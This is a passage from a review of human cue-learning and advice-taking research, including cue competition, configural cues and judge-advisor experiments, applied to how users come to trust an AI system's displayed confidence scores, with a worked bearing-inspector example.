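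The name, scale and apparent source of a displayed confidence score could each affect how people use it. In *Taking advice, using information and knowing what you are doing*, Harries and Harvey (2000) had people forecast sales from four cues and state how much weight they gave each. The stated weights were more appropriate when the cues varied along the same dimension as the forecasts.

A sales forecaster who sees a figure in units sold can adjust the forecast directly toward it, while a figure for advertising spending must first be converted into sales. An AI's confidence percentage needs no conversion if the user is judging the probability that the answer is right, so users should be relatively good at describing how much they rely on it. But because the scale affects how much weight people give a cue, a fair comparison between "advice" and "information" requires showing both groups identical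 numbers on the same scale.

Harries and Harvey also found that people's stated weights were very close to the weights they thought they should have used. AI users who say they "mostly ignored" a score may likewise be describing how they think they should have treated it. Averages of the weights people stated on each trial were more appropriate than weights stated once at the end, so an experimenter who wants reports from users should collect them on each trial.

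How a probability is written also matters. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, by Strueder and Windschitl, describes 2022 work by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people received two forecasts of the same event. People were more likely to make a forecast more extreme than both when the two were verbal, such as "rather likely", than when they were numeric. By extension, a user who is already fairly sure of an answer might become surer on seeing that the AI is "very confident", but average the two judgments on seeing "85%".

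Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, ran four experiments on how people choose between forecasts from an algorithm and forecasts from human judgment. In two of them, the forecasts' labels influenced people's choices. In another, guidance showing the accuracy of both kinds of forecast could eliminate the effects of outcome feedback on preferences. This is more encouraging than Miller's result, perhaps because a record of accuracy is easier to use than a correlation. But choosing between two forecasts is a different task from deciding how much to change one's trust when a score rises from 60% to 90%.

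### What "AI confidence: 90%" suggests

The word "confidence" suggests that higher scores go with better answers. People tend to expect a positive relation even when a cue has no name, so the two expectations reinforce each other here, whereas they conflicted in the loan problem. A reversed confidence score should therefore be harder to learn than a negative cue called "monthly debt", and possibly harder than one called "Cue 1". Sniezek's results give reason to doubt the second comparison, since misleading names helped those students learn a cue's direction.

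The percent sign also suggests how strongly the score predicts accuracy, because answers marked 90% should be right nine times in ten. People seem to accept this only partly. Before any feedback, participants in Li and Steyvers' 2026 experiment expected accuracy to rise with the score, but less steeply than if they had taken the percentages literally.

A confidence of "90%" also implies some errors, but users who know this may still change their minds too much after one. In 1980 Brehmer and Kuylenstierna gave people a task whose content suggested that the cues were only probabilistically related to the criterion. People behaved the same with or without that content.

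Miller's and Adelman's results also make it less certain that a warning would correct a misleading score. A notice that answers marked 60% and 90% are equally accurate contradicts both the word "confidence" and the number beside each answer. Users have to believe the notice and remember it whenever they see a score. The notice is easier to understand than Miller's correlations, though, because it requires no statistical training. It might work better to remove the word "confidence" or to replace each score with the measured accuracy of answers with that score. For system C, the replacement would always be 75%, because its answers are right 75% of the time at both scores.

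### Testing the name directly

To isolate the effect of the name, an experimenter could show everyone the same AI answers, numbers and outcomes, but call the numbers "AI confidence" for one group and "sensor reading" for another. Muchinsky and Dudycha made the same kind of comparison between loan names and "Cue 1". The experimenter should vary the percent sign separately, which makes four groups: "AI confidence: 90%", "AI confidence: 90", "Sensor reading: 90%" and "Sensor reading: 90". If only one of the names came with a percent sign, a difference between the groups could come from either the name or the sign.

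Participants would all judge how likely the AI's answer is to be right. The question needs the same wording in every group, because Gonzalez found in 1984 that calling a judgment a "guess" or a "hit" affected people's judgments. Participants should answer it for several scores before they see any outcomes, to measure the expectations that the name alone creates. The table shows the predictions from the earlier experiments for the two most different groups.

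| How accuracy changes with the score | "AI confidence: 90%" | "Sensor reading: 90" |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as the numbers imply | Judgments are nearly right from the first trial | Judgments start too flat and catch up with feedback |
| Stays the same | Judgments start much too steep | Judgments start slightly too steep |
| Falls | Judgments start far from the truth, and may be slow to change | Judgments start closer to the truth, with some bias toward a rising relation |

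The flat case can also show whether the name affects anything besides users' starting beliefs. Li and Steyvers' error-correction model predicts how quickly a wrong starting belief should fade. Suppose users of system C start with the average beliefs of Li and Steyvers' participants and have learning rates of 0.2. At first, their trust in answers marked 90% is 18 or 19 points higher than their trust in answers marked 60%. On average, this gap should shrink to roughly 12 points after 20 trials and 5 points after 100. If users instead start with the right baseline trust and no expectation about the score, the average gap should stay near zero.

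If the difference between the groups shrinks at about this rate, the name probably changes only what people believe at the start. If it hardly shrinks, people may be explaining away errors that contradict the name, or paying less attention to outcomes because they think they already know what the score means. A faster decline in the "AI confidence" group would fit Sniezek's finding that even a misleading name can help people learn. The experimenter would need to estimate learning rates from the participants' judgments, because slower learning in general would also make the difference last longer.

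## Experiments on competition between cues

How much people learn about a confidence score can depend on the other cues they see. Psychologists distinguish two forms of competition between cues. In overshadowing, two cues learned together each gain less weight than they would have alone. In blocking, a cue that already predicts the outcome prevents learning about a cue added later.

Both ideas come from conditioning research. Ivan Pavlov reported in the 1920s that dogs trained to expect food after a strong and a weak stimulus presented together might not respond to the weak one alone. Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking in rats in the 1960s. The rats first learned that a noise preceded a shock, then received shocks after the noise and a light together. They showed little fear of the light alone, although rats trained with the noise and light together from the start did fear it.

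### How competition works in the delta rule

The delta rule predicts both effects because all the cues present share a single prediction error. Suppose the outcome always follows the cues and is coded as 1, and every cue has the same learning rate. A cue trained alone reaches a weight of 1. Two new cues that always appear together gain weight equally on every trial, so learning stops when each reaches 0.5. If one cue is already at 0.9 when the other is introduced, only 0.1 is left to learn. The two cues split it equally, so the new cue ends at 0.05.

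This argument assumes that the cues never disagree. Suppose instead that an inspector and an AI each judge whether a bearing is worn (+1) or sound (−1), with both verdicts equally common. When they agree, both weights change by the same amount, so the gap between the weights does not change. When they disagree, one weight rises by as much as the other falls. With a learning rate of 0.05, each disagreement moves the gap, on average, a tenth of the way to its correct value.

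| Correlation between the verdicts | Cases on which they disagree | Cases needed to halve the effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 69 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 138 |
| 1 | 0% | Never |

In every row but the last, halving the effect takes about seven disagreements, and the inspector has to find out who was right each time. With enough disagreements, the delta rule gets close to the regression weights whichever cue came first. Blocking can therefore last only if the cues nearly always agree, if there are few trials, or if people pay less attention to the later cue, which the simple rule doesn't allow for.

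People also don't always block cues when the delta rule predicts they will. Uengoer, Lachnit and Pearce (2020) told participants which foods a hypothetical patient had eaten and asked them to predict stomachaches. Food A led to a stomachache both alone and with food X. B and Y together also led to one, but C and Y together did not. Under the delta rule, X should end with a weight of 0, because A already predicts the stomachache, and Y should end at about 0.33. But participants regarded X as a better predictor than Y. They may have noticed only that a stomachache followed every meal with X but just some of the meals with Y.

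### Unrelated cues

When cues are uncorrelated, the delta rule predicts no competition on average, since each weight moves toward its own cue's validity. But when people predicted a number from two statistically independent cues in *Cue Competition Effects* (Busemeyer, Myung and McDaniel, 1993), raising the validity of one cue reduced the influence of the other. In a second *Cue Competition Effects* paper, Busemeyer, Myung and McDaniel proved that many network models of learning, including those based on the delta rule, can't produce this result.

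Kruschke and Johansen found a similar effect in 1998 with two-valued cues. They kept one cue's validity fixed and showed it alone, with a useless cue, with an equally valid cue or with a better one. People used the fixed cue less as the other cue's validity rose. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because ignoring the poorer cue can be the most accurate strategy in a two-choice task, as it was for Castellan's students. In a numerical task, the best weight for an independent cue doesn't depend on the other cue's validity. Kruschke and Johansen attribute the effect to limited attention.

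Children show the same kind of limit. In 1969 Eimas trained 270 children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade with two, three or four cues, each of which was enough on its own to give the right answer. Children trained with more cues learned less about each one.

Dudycha and Naylor's 1966 experiment is harder to interpret. A second cue helped people with a weak first cue but hurt those with a strong one. The amount of extra information can't explain this difference, because adding a cue with a validity of 0.40 to one of 0.80 raises the best achievable correlation by 12%, exactly as much as adding 0.20 to 0.40. But all six groups had two cues, so the experiment had no single-cue group of its own for comparison. Participants also weighted the cues nearly correctly, which leaves little room for competition. The effect of competition seems to vary a lot between tasks, and it may be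 small when people have only two numerical cues and plenty of practice.

### Conspicuous cues

A cue can also attract attention by being conspicuous. As the attention account predicts, a cue's salience in the 1998 experiments made little difference when people saw only that cue, but a large difference when a useless cue appeared beside it.

Edgell had proposed a different explanation in 1992, that people misremember inconspicuous cues. Suppose disease X follows a blue figure 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time. Someone who misremembers the color on one trial in five will think X follows blue only 62% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). In the 1992 study, the more often people misremembered a cue, the less they used it, and the correlation was almost perfect.

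The attention and memory explanations predict different effects of a salient but useless cue. If attention is limited, such a cue should reduce people's use of a good cue. If memory is the problem, the useless cue's salience shouldn't matter, because the cue seems equally unrelated to the outcome however badly people remember it. Edgell tested this twice in 1996 and found no reliable effect. Kruschke and Johansen did find one in 1999, using pairs of words as cues, and argued that the earlier experiments were too small to detect it. Edgell and colleagues question whether people in the 1999 experiment understood how the words formed pairs. But they acknowledge that their own later experiment contradicts the memory explanation, because salience made no difference to a cue shown alone.

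The resemblance between the circle and the label "O" had a large effect in those later experiments. When a circle usually meant "X", students gave shape a weight of only 0.03 to 0.04 even after 400 trials, compared with at least 0.13 when a circle had usually meant "O". An AI's answer may have a similar advantage over other cues, because it uses the same words as the user's answer.

### Cues that overlap

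Real cues are often correlated with each other, and researchers ran more than a dozen experiments on such cues in the late 1960s and 1970s. The early ones suggested that overlap helps. In Schenck's 1968 dissertation, people became more accurate and more consistent as two equally valid cues became more correlated. But Schmitt and Dudycha point out that Schenck had to raise the cues' validities to keep the outcome equally predictable. For two such cues to correlate 0.90 with the outcome together, each must correlate 0.64 with it when the cues are uncorrelated, and 0.85 when they correlate 0.80 with each other. Schenck had partly allowed for this by including other groups whose validities stayed fixed, and their consistency still rose with overlap, though less strongly.

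Schmitt and Dudycha kept both the validities and the predictability constant. In one of their experiments, the two cues had validities of 0.60 and 0.20 and correlated either 0.89 or −0.63 with each other. At 0.89, the best weights are 2.03 and −1.61, because the second cue is useful mainly for canceling errors in the first. The students' tendency to stay closer to the validities hurts their achievement here. A perfectly consistent person who used the validities as weights would have an achievement of 0.51, compared with 0.60 for using only the better cue and 0.95 for using the best weights. With the negative correlation, using the validities as weights would give 0.80.

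The students' achievement was about the same in both conditions, but for different reasons. Those with positively correlated cues applied poor weights consistently, while those with negatively correlated cues applied better weights less consistently.

Armelius and Armelius reached a similar conclusion in 1974 from an experiment with 64 students, summarized by Holzworth. The students learned how each cue was related to the outcome but did not use the correlation between the cues. They may have noticed it, though. In a 1973 experiment, students who reproduced the correlation from memory came close to the true value whenever the cues were correlated. In a 1975 experiment, 82 students underestimated such correlations by about half, but those who were better at detecting them did no better at the task.

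People sometimes learn the right weights for overlapping cues. Brehmer found in 1974 that they did so when the outcome was highly predictable, but not when it was less predictable. In a 1975 experiment by Armelius and Armelius, ten of 24 students did better than they could have by using only each cue's correlation with the outcome.

More cues give people more chances to count the same information more than once. In 1970 Miller and Sarafino gave people five cues, and in one group the three weakest correlated 0.75 with one another. That group put too much weight on those three cues. An AI display that shows one score as a percentage, a colored bar and a verbal label might have the same effect.

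### When a low weight is correct

A user who gives a valid cue little weight may have failed to learn about it, or may be correctly discounting information that another cue already provides. The table shows how the best weights change with the overlap between cues for the inspector in the earlier example, whose AI score had a validity of 0.6 and whose own evidence had a validity of 0.4. The last column gives the best prediction, in standard deviations above average, when both cues are one standard deviation above average.

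| Correlation between the cues | Best weight for the AI score | Best weight for own evidence | Best prediction when both are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.22 | 0.56 |

At a correlation of 0.67, the inspector's own evidence has the same validity as before but adds nothing to the AI score, so ignoring it is correct. Researchers should compare the inspector's weights with the best weights, because comparing them with the validities would make this look like competition. They can also distinguish correct discounting from competition by hiding the score on some trials. An inspector who is discounting correctly still knows how valid their own evidence is and will go back to using it, but one who never learned its validity can't.

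Failing to discount doesn't always reduce achievement much. If the cues correlated at 0.5, a perfectly consistent inspector who used the validities as weights would reach an achievement of 0.60, compared with 0.61 for the best weights. But their predictions would be too extreme. When both cues were high, they would predict a value one standard deviation above average instead of two-thirds of one. An AI user who failed to discount would rank cases almost as well as possible but become too confident whenever the AI agreed with them.

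People may also seem to allow for overlap between cues without having noticed it. In 1975 Lichtenstein, Earle and Slovic trained 40 students on two cues separately, then showed them both together. The students seemed to make a suitably cautious prediction from each cue and average the two predictions. In the inspector's case, averaging would give 0.5 at every level of overlap, which is much too cautious for unrelated cues but nearly right for cues with a correlation of 0.8.

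### Scores that arrive late and scores that were always there

Cue-learning experiments offer a rough comparison for a user who has learned to rely on their own evidence before an AI score arrives. Edgell and Morrissey (1987) ran five experiments with 446 students in which some information became relevant partway through. Students made less use of a single cue when it became relevant late, and the longer the delay, the less they used it. However, the cue had been on the screen all along, so they may have learned to ignore it, whereas users have had no chance to learn to ignore a newly installed AI score.

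In 1986 Sniezek and Reeves had 64 students make 150 predictions from one number. In part of the session, the students also saw the average past outcome for that number. Seeing the average greatly improved their predictions, although blocking should have made them ignore it because it is a fixed function of the cue they already had. Their predictions clustered around the average, but they didn't copy it. People can evidently use a new cue at once if they understand what it is, and most users will think they understand a confidence score.

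If a user already trusts a new score when it is introduced, the delta rule predicts that the score can lose weight, whereas in ordinary blocking it would gain little. Suppose the user gives their own evidence a weight of 0.9 and expects enough of the score to give it 0.6 immediately. If the two never disagree, their total of 1.5 is too high by 0.5, and feedback reduces each weight by 0.25, leaving the score at 0.35. A newcomer who has the score from the start also gives it 0.6, but gives their own evidence nothing at first. Feedback then raises each weight by 0.2, leaving the score at 0.8.

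| User | Final weight for own evidence | Final weight for the AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned own evidence first | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Always had the score | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The experienced user loses some trust in their own evidence, although it is still as good as before. The newcomer does just as well while the score is available but much worse without it. *Cue competition in human associative learning* reports a similar pattern in a task where people responded to a series of signals. People who could predict the next signal from two cues learned about as much as people with only one, but did markedly worse when a test separated the cues.

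Cues may compete less if people don't think of the confidence score as a cause. Waldmann (2000), in *Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning*, argues from four experiments that people take the direction of causation into account. One sufficient cause can make another unnecessary, which isn't true of two symptoms of the same disease. A confidence score doesn't cause an answer to be right, so users may treat it more like a symptom.

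An experiment could give the two kinds of user in the table the same cases, including some where the AI and the user's evidence disagree. With a learning rate of 0.05, the delta rule predicts that about 4% of the initial difference between the groups will remain after 30 disagreements with feedback. If a large difference remained, and the participants' estimated learning rates were not much lower than 0.05, the more likely explanation would be that one group had stopped paying attention to a useful cue.

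## Experiments on cues whose meaning depends on other cues

In most of the experiments described so far, a cue points the same way whatever the other cues show. In a configural relation, however, one cue can raise, lower or eliminate another's validity, or reverse the direction it points, as Edgell, Harbison and colleagues explain in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*.

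In the extreme case, two cues are useless separately but useful together. Suppose a student has to predict whether people will answer yes to a question, knowing only their sex and whether they are married. The table gives made-up figures for the share of people who say yes.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Single | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Married and single together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

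A student who uses only one cue can do no better than chance, but one who uses both can be right 80% of the time. Additive weights can't capture this relation, because a weight that raised the predicted chance of a yes from married men would do the same for married women. In a lens model analysis, both of the best weights would be 0, and even a student's perfect knowledge of the relation would appear only in the residual term, C.

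### Evidence that people learn configural relations

By the late 1960s, additive models had fitted people's judgments in one experiment after another. Brehmer suspected this was because experimenters kept giving people additive tasks. In Brehmer's 1969 experiment with 40 students, summarized by Holzworth, people learned configural relations when the task contained them.

Edgell and Castellan (1973) ran three experiments with 198 students, using cues that each had two values. Students learned to use the combination of cues when only the combination was informative, and also when one or both cues were informative on their own. Edgell (1978) reanalyzed the data and found that how much students used the individual cues did not depend on how much they used the combination.

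Thorngate's 1973 dissertation used sex and marital status as cues in the task. Some students had to learn that one characteristic predicted the answer, and others that only the combination did. Both groups learned at almost the same rate. But when one characteristic and the combination both mattered, students learned about the combination more slowly. A configural relation seems harder to learn when there is a simpler relation to learn first.

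In Norman's 1974 experiment, 40 students felt two hand movements and had to reproduce a weighted average of them. Two of the four weighting rules were ordinary additive rules, which gave more weight to either the first or the second movement. The other two were configural rules, which gave more weight to either the shorter or the longer movement, so each movement's weight depended on how its length compared with the other's. Students learned the configural rules slightly faster than the additive ones.

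Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) also found that a configural rule was easier to learn than an additive one. People sorted items with three two-valued features. They learned a rule like the one in the table, with a third feature that didn't matter, more easily than a majority rule, which put each item in the category that at least two of its features favored. A majority rule is additive because applying it only requires counting features. Palmeri, McKinley, Glauthier and their coauthors (1994) found the same order of difficulty. The rules in these experiments had no exceptions, though, so one error was enough to refute a wrong hypothesis, which isn't the case with a confidence score.

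### When people settle for adding

People often add cues together when nobody has told them how to combine them. Brehmer and Qvarnström (1976) told 64 students the weight of each symptom of a fictitious disease and the form of its relation to the diagnosis, but not how to combine the symptoms, and most students added them. Mellers (1980) trained 94 people with feedback on pairs of numbers. They learned an additive, linear rule much sooner than the other rules, although their judgments eventually showed the properties of those rules too.

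Two studies found the opposite tendency. In Meyer (1987), people learning to judge the quality of a new kind of product used configural rules even when the true rule was additive. Koh (1993) found that 15 students learned to multiply two cues more easily than to add them. Koh's result is less of an exception than it looks, because the students were multiplying powers of a line's length and angle. This amounts to adding on a logarithmic scale, and people may perceive such quantities roughly logarithmically.

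People can also stop looking further once they find one good cue. In 1974 Stockburger and Erickson gave two groups of 16 students items with four features. One group could predict the outcome from single features, combinations of features or the whole pattern, and it relied mainly on the best feature or perhaps the best two. The other group could predict the outcome only from the whole pattern and did worse.

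Edgell and colleagues measured how far people fall short by having 181 students each make 400 diagnoses, choosing between two kinds of flu from a figure's color, shape and size. For one group, color pointed to the right flu 90% of the time at one size and 50% at the other, so size determined whether color was worth using. For another group, size did the same for shape. For the remaining group, color was right 90% of the time and shape 50% at one size, and the reverse was true at the other, so size determined which of the two cues to use. The researchers call size in this last condition a configural indicator, and they think such indicators are common in real life. For example, a doctor may use one symptom to decide which test to run.

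The table is calculated from the groups' average weights over the last 80 trials.

| What size determined | Students followed the cue when it was right 90% of the time | Students followed it when it was right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use color | 75% | 67% |
| Whether to use shape | 68% | 54% |
| Whether to use color or shape | 77% | 55% |

In the first row, students still followed color two-thirds of the time when it was worthless. The configural indicator helped, with a gap of 22 points between the two columns, compared with 8 and 14 without it. A follow-up with 407 students used color, shape and size in turn as the indicator. It found gaps of 20 to 30 points with an indicator and 10 to 18 without one.

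The indicator did not help when the cues no longer formed a single figure. Another 96 students saw the same relations among separately named symptoms, such as a stuffy or runny nose and fever or chills. The gaps were only 0 to 6 points, with or without an indicator. This is discouraging for AI displays, which usually show the score in one place and the details of the case in another.

How much people learn to use a pair of cues also depends on whether the pair is informative from the start. In 1983 Edgell trained 56 students for 480 trials on a task in which one cue was always informative. For one group, the pair of cues also became informative after trial 120. These students learned to use the pair, but much less than students for whom it had been informative from the start. In a follow-up with 100 students, a switch after 40 trials reduced use of the pair as much as a switch after 200.

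In some configural relations, one cue reverses the direction in which another predicts the outcome. Camerer found in 1981 that people could learn such reversals but applied them so inconsistently that their predictions became less accurate. The cues' names, and the beliefs that came with them, were crucial to learning the reversals.

### Patterns, rules or extra weights

People could learn a configural relation by remembering whole cases. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, propose that people judge a new case entirely from stored examples, which come to mind according to how similar they are to it. On this account, married men and married women are different examples. Thorngate's students seemed to store cases this way, since they took less time to estimate how often each of the four types of person said yes than how often people with a single characteristic,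 such as being married, did.

Memory for whole cases can also explain why people use configural information less than single cues of equal validity. Suppose that a stored example counts for 1 if it matches the new case on both cues, 0.2 if it differs on one and 0.04 if it differs on both. In the table of invented answers, weighting examples this way would lower the estimate for married men from 80% to 63%. If 80% of all married people and 20% of all single people said yes, it would lower the estimate only to 70%. The estimate falls further in the configural case because single men and married women, who each differ from married men on one cue, both mostly said no, whereas in the single-cue case married women mostly said yes.

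Stored examples alone don't explain the harm from delay, since examples from 200 uninformative trials should do more harm than examples from 40. RASHNL, the attention model by Kruschke and Johansen, accounts for weaker learning after a delay, but it could not explain why a configural indicator helped in the flu experiments. With the three cues equally salient, as earlier experiments required, at best it predicted equal configural use with and without an indicator.

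Another possibility is that people test rules. Norman's students reported on every trial which rule they thought was correct, and the results suggested that they learned the right one all at once. In 1976 Armelius and Armelius asked 100 people how they had combined two cues. Forty-six described different rules for different parts of the range, and they performed best. Only seven used one rule throughout, and the other 47 gave incomplete or inconsistent descriptions. Rule testing could explain the effect of delay, because someone who has found a rule that works has little reason to try another. Castellan and Edgell's hypothesis model also predicted, without being fitted to the students' data, that a configural indicator would help. The model cannot explain why the cues' appearance mattered so much.

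The remaining account adds weights for combinations of cues to the weights for single cues. *A Configural-Cue Network Model of Animal and Human Associative Learning* (Gluck, Bower and Hee, 1989) describes a network of this kind that learns by correcting errors. If all combinations are equally common, "married" comes up on half the trials and "married man" on a quarter, so the network has fewer chances to adjust the weight for the combination. This fits the slower learning in Thorngate's mixed task. It fits the delay experiments less well, because if people normally learn single cues first and combinations later, a pair that becomes informative after only 40 of 480 trials should end up with nearly its full weight.

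In 1995 Edgell and Roe found that people used an informative pair of cues more when one cue in the pair was also informative by itself than when the individually informative cue was outside the pair. Several of their results fit neither the hypothesis model nor Gluck and Bower's network. People probably use more than one method, and which one they use may depend on how easily they can see the cues as a single pattern.

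### Routine and unusual cases

Suppose the inspector in the workshop now gets a verdict from the AI, "worn" or "sound", with a confidence score. Most bearings are a familiar make, but some are unusual. The table covers only verdicts with a score of 90%.

| Type of bearing | Share of cases | AI right | Inspector right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Unusual | 20% | 60% | 80% |
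| All | 100% | 88% | 80% |

The displayed score of 90% looks sound because it is close to the pooled accuracy of 88%. An inspector who always follows the AI will be right 88% of the time. One who follows it only on routine bearings will be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of the time.

The better rule is configural, since the make of the bearing changes what the AI's verdict is worth. An inspector who gives the verdict the same weight on every bearing can't follow this rule. Adding a separate weight for the make wouldn't help, because it would only push the inspector toward "worn" or "sound" whenever a bearing was of an unusual make.

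The evidence for the better rule accumulates slowly. Suppose that the AI displays 90% on a quarter of its verdicts for each make, that the inspector always learns the true outcome, and that the AI's errors and the inspector's are independent within each type of bearing. The next table shows what the inspector would see, on average, in the verdicts displayed at 90% among 100 decisions.

| Type of bearing | Cases at 90% | AI errors | Disagreements the AI wins | Disagreements the inspector wins |
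|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20 | 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Unusual | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| All | 25 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Five unusual bearings are very few to learn from. In their first 100 decisions, about 13% of inspectors would see no AI error on an unusual bearing rated at 90% confidence. Meanwhile, the pooled record of disagreements favors the AI by almost two to one. By the same sample-size formula as before, an inspector needs about 11 unusual bearings, or 220 decisions, to detect that "90%" means 60% on them, and about 36, or 720 decisions, to detect that their own 80% is better.

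The inspector therefore has to notice that the AI's errors come mostly from unusual makes, and that their own judgment is more accurate than the AI's on those makes. An inspector who notices only the errors might stop trusting the AI's 90% confidence on any bearing, and would then be right 80% of the time, which is worse than always following the AI.

Learning the rule partially can also be worse than not learning it. The students in the flu experiment followed the good cue too rarely and the worthless one too often. If the inspector followed the AI at the same rates when the two disagreed, the inspector would be right only 86% or 87% of the time, losing more accuracy on routine bearings than they gained on unusual ones.

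### What would help or hinder the inspector

Most of the results suggest slow or incomplete learning. A bearing's make changes the value of the AI's verdict but not of the inspector's own judgment, so it resembles the flu conditions without a configural indicator, where students did worse. It would be closer to an indicator if the inspector were also better at judging unusual bearings than routine ones. Training inspectors on routine bearings first could do lasting harm if the effect of delay applies here too. Unusual bearings are also rare, and Bauer's students underestimated the validity of rare cues.

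An experiment by O'Connor, Doherty and Tweney (1989) comes close to the inspector's problem. Thirty students predicted an outcome from two cues, with five noisy readings of each on every trial. For some students, one cue also failed on 30% of trials, when a reading could be unrelated to what it was supposed to measure. Their task was more predictable than the other students', but their achievement was lower.

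The inspector has a better chance if unusual makes are easy to recognize and there is an obvious reason for the AI to struggle with them, such as a lack of training examples. Camerer's results suggest that believing the AI struggles with unusual makes could matter more than extra trials. An inspector who hasn't been told that the make matters has to discover it. In a 1988 study by Klayman, 36 students learned to predict the behavior of a computer display partly from cues that nobody had identified for them, and they learned more effectively when they could design their own tests. An inspector could test the AI by giving it unusual bearings whose wear is already known.

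Showing the make and the score as a single item, such as "90%, unusual make", might also help people see them as one pattern, though joining two labels may not produce the advantage of a single figure. It would be more reliable to display 95% for routine bearings and 60% for unusual ones. The inspector would then have no configural relation to learn and could compare each score directly with their own 80%.

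## Experiments on learning to weight human advisors

An inspector who weighs an AI's verdict against their own judgment is taking advice, and psychologists have run experiments on advice from other people since the 1980s. Taking advice resembles cue learning because people have to learn from outcomes how much weight to give an advisor's opinion. It differs in that people usually have an opinion of their own, and an advisor can sound surer than their record justifies.

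### The judge-advisor task

In the repeated judge-advisor task, the participant makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, gives a final estimate and then learns the right answer. The usual measure of the advisor's influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an inspector thinks a bearing has 100 micrometers of wear, a colleague thinks it has 160, and the inspector settles on 124. The weight of advice is 24/60, or 0.4. Ignoring the colleague would give 0, and adopting the colleague's figure would give 1.

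The best weight for the colleague's estimate depends on how large the colleague's errors are relative to the inspector's. If the two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the best weight is the variance of the inspector's errors divided by the sum of both variances. This is 0.5 for an equally accurate colleague and 0.8 for one whose errors are typically half the size of the inspector's.

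The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate and unstable when the two are close. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had people judge directions of motion and left out trials on which the two answers were less than 5 degrees apart. The version in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) ignores the direction of the change, so an inspector who moved away from the colleague's figure, from 100 to 76, would also score 0.4. Different methods can also give different weights for the same data. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight on a human expert's forecast was 0.55 when estimated with a fitted model and 0.44 when calculated as the weight of advice.

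### Learning which advisor is more accurate

*Learning to Use and Assess Advice about Risk* (Twyman, Harries and Harvey, 2006) reports that people with several advisors tend to start with the median of the advisors' opinions, then move toward a weighted average as they learn which advisors are more accurate. People's judgments improve with practice, but less than an ideal Bayesian learner's would.

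People can give the more accurate of two advisors far less weight than they should. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008), 152 students estimated the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving and mining, using figures from two advisors. The standard deviation of the advisors' errors was 5% of the true risk for one and 20% for the other. The students saw the true risk after each of the first 16 judgments but not after the last 16, when they gave the better advisor a 0.58 to 0.61 share of their trust, with 0.5 meaning equal trust.

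The best share would have been 0.94. The better advisor should have been closer to the truth on about 84% of trials, which is 13 or 14 of the first 16, so lack of evidence doesn't explain the difference. The table shows what a perfectly consistent person would lose by weighting these advisors too equally.

| Share of weight on the better advisor | Standard deviation of the resulting error |
|---|---|
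| 0.50 | 10.3% |
| 0.60 | 8.5% |
| 0.94 | 4.9% |
| 1.00 | 5.0% |

Flattened weights greatly reduce accuracy here because the advisors are so unequal, and a student who ignored the worse one would have done almost as well as possible. But the students may have flattened their weights less than the 0.6 share implies. The researchers calculated the share from how close each judgment was to each advisor's figure, and random scatter in the judgments moves that share toward 0.5.

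In Fischer and Harvey (1999), *Combining forecasts*, participants who saw the outcome after each combined forecast learned to weight the separate forecasts appropriately. They still did no better than a simple average, mainly because their judgments contained random error. A statistical model that applied their weights without error beat the average. In two further experiments, participants beat the average themselves once they could see each forecaster's average percentage error, updated every period. This fits the cue-learning results in which task information helped more than seeing outcomes.

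So people do learn which advisor is better, but in at least one experiment they seem to have weighted the advisors too equally. They may not usually do this, since Fischer and Harvey's participants got the weights about right.

People may also know more about advice than they use. In *Using Advice and Assessing Its Quality* (Harvey, Harries and Fischer, 2000), participants with four advisors made judgments and also estimated the probability that each piece of advice was correct. Combining the advice according to those probabilities gave better results than the participants' own judgments. The 2008 risk experiment seems to contradict this, because the students' judgments distinguished between the two advisors more sharply than their trust ratings did. But those ratings measured general trust at the end of a session, not the probability that a particular piece of advice was right, and they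 were also higher for advisors who shared the students' values.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) report in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that an advisor's reputation forms quickly and is easier to lose than to gain. Simple error correction predicts the same when people already expect the advisor to be right.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

In their first study, Sah and colleagues had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs. Each participant had one advisor, whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30% and who was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them. Participants saw the correct weight each time. They later rated the advisor's credibility from 1 to 5:

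| Advisor | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

In these ratings, participants scored advisors lower for misplaced confidence, but the advisors' confidence had no significant effect on how much advice participants took. The weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

Stanciu and Fiser point out that these participants had nothing to gain from tracking confidence, because each advisor was always right or always wrong. In their own experiment, tracking it would have helped. Sixty people watched two fictitious players guess which of two pictures showed a particular alien, and saw the right answer after each of 120 trials. Every 30 trials they also saw both players' accuracy and average confidence so far. They then made 60 bets without seeing the pictures or getting feedback. The players always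 disagreed, so each bet was a choice between them.

People sometimes chose the less confident player, which they would not have done if they had taken confidence at face value. The table shows how many points less confident a player could be and still be chosen half the time.

| Pair of players | Head start the record justified | Average head start given |
|---|---|---|
| Equally confident, one more accurate | 15 points to the more accurate | 15 points to the more accurate |
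| Equally accurate, one calibrated and one underconfident | 15 points to the underconfident | 4 points to the calibrated |
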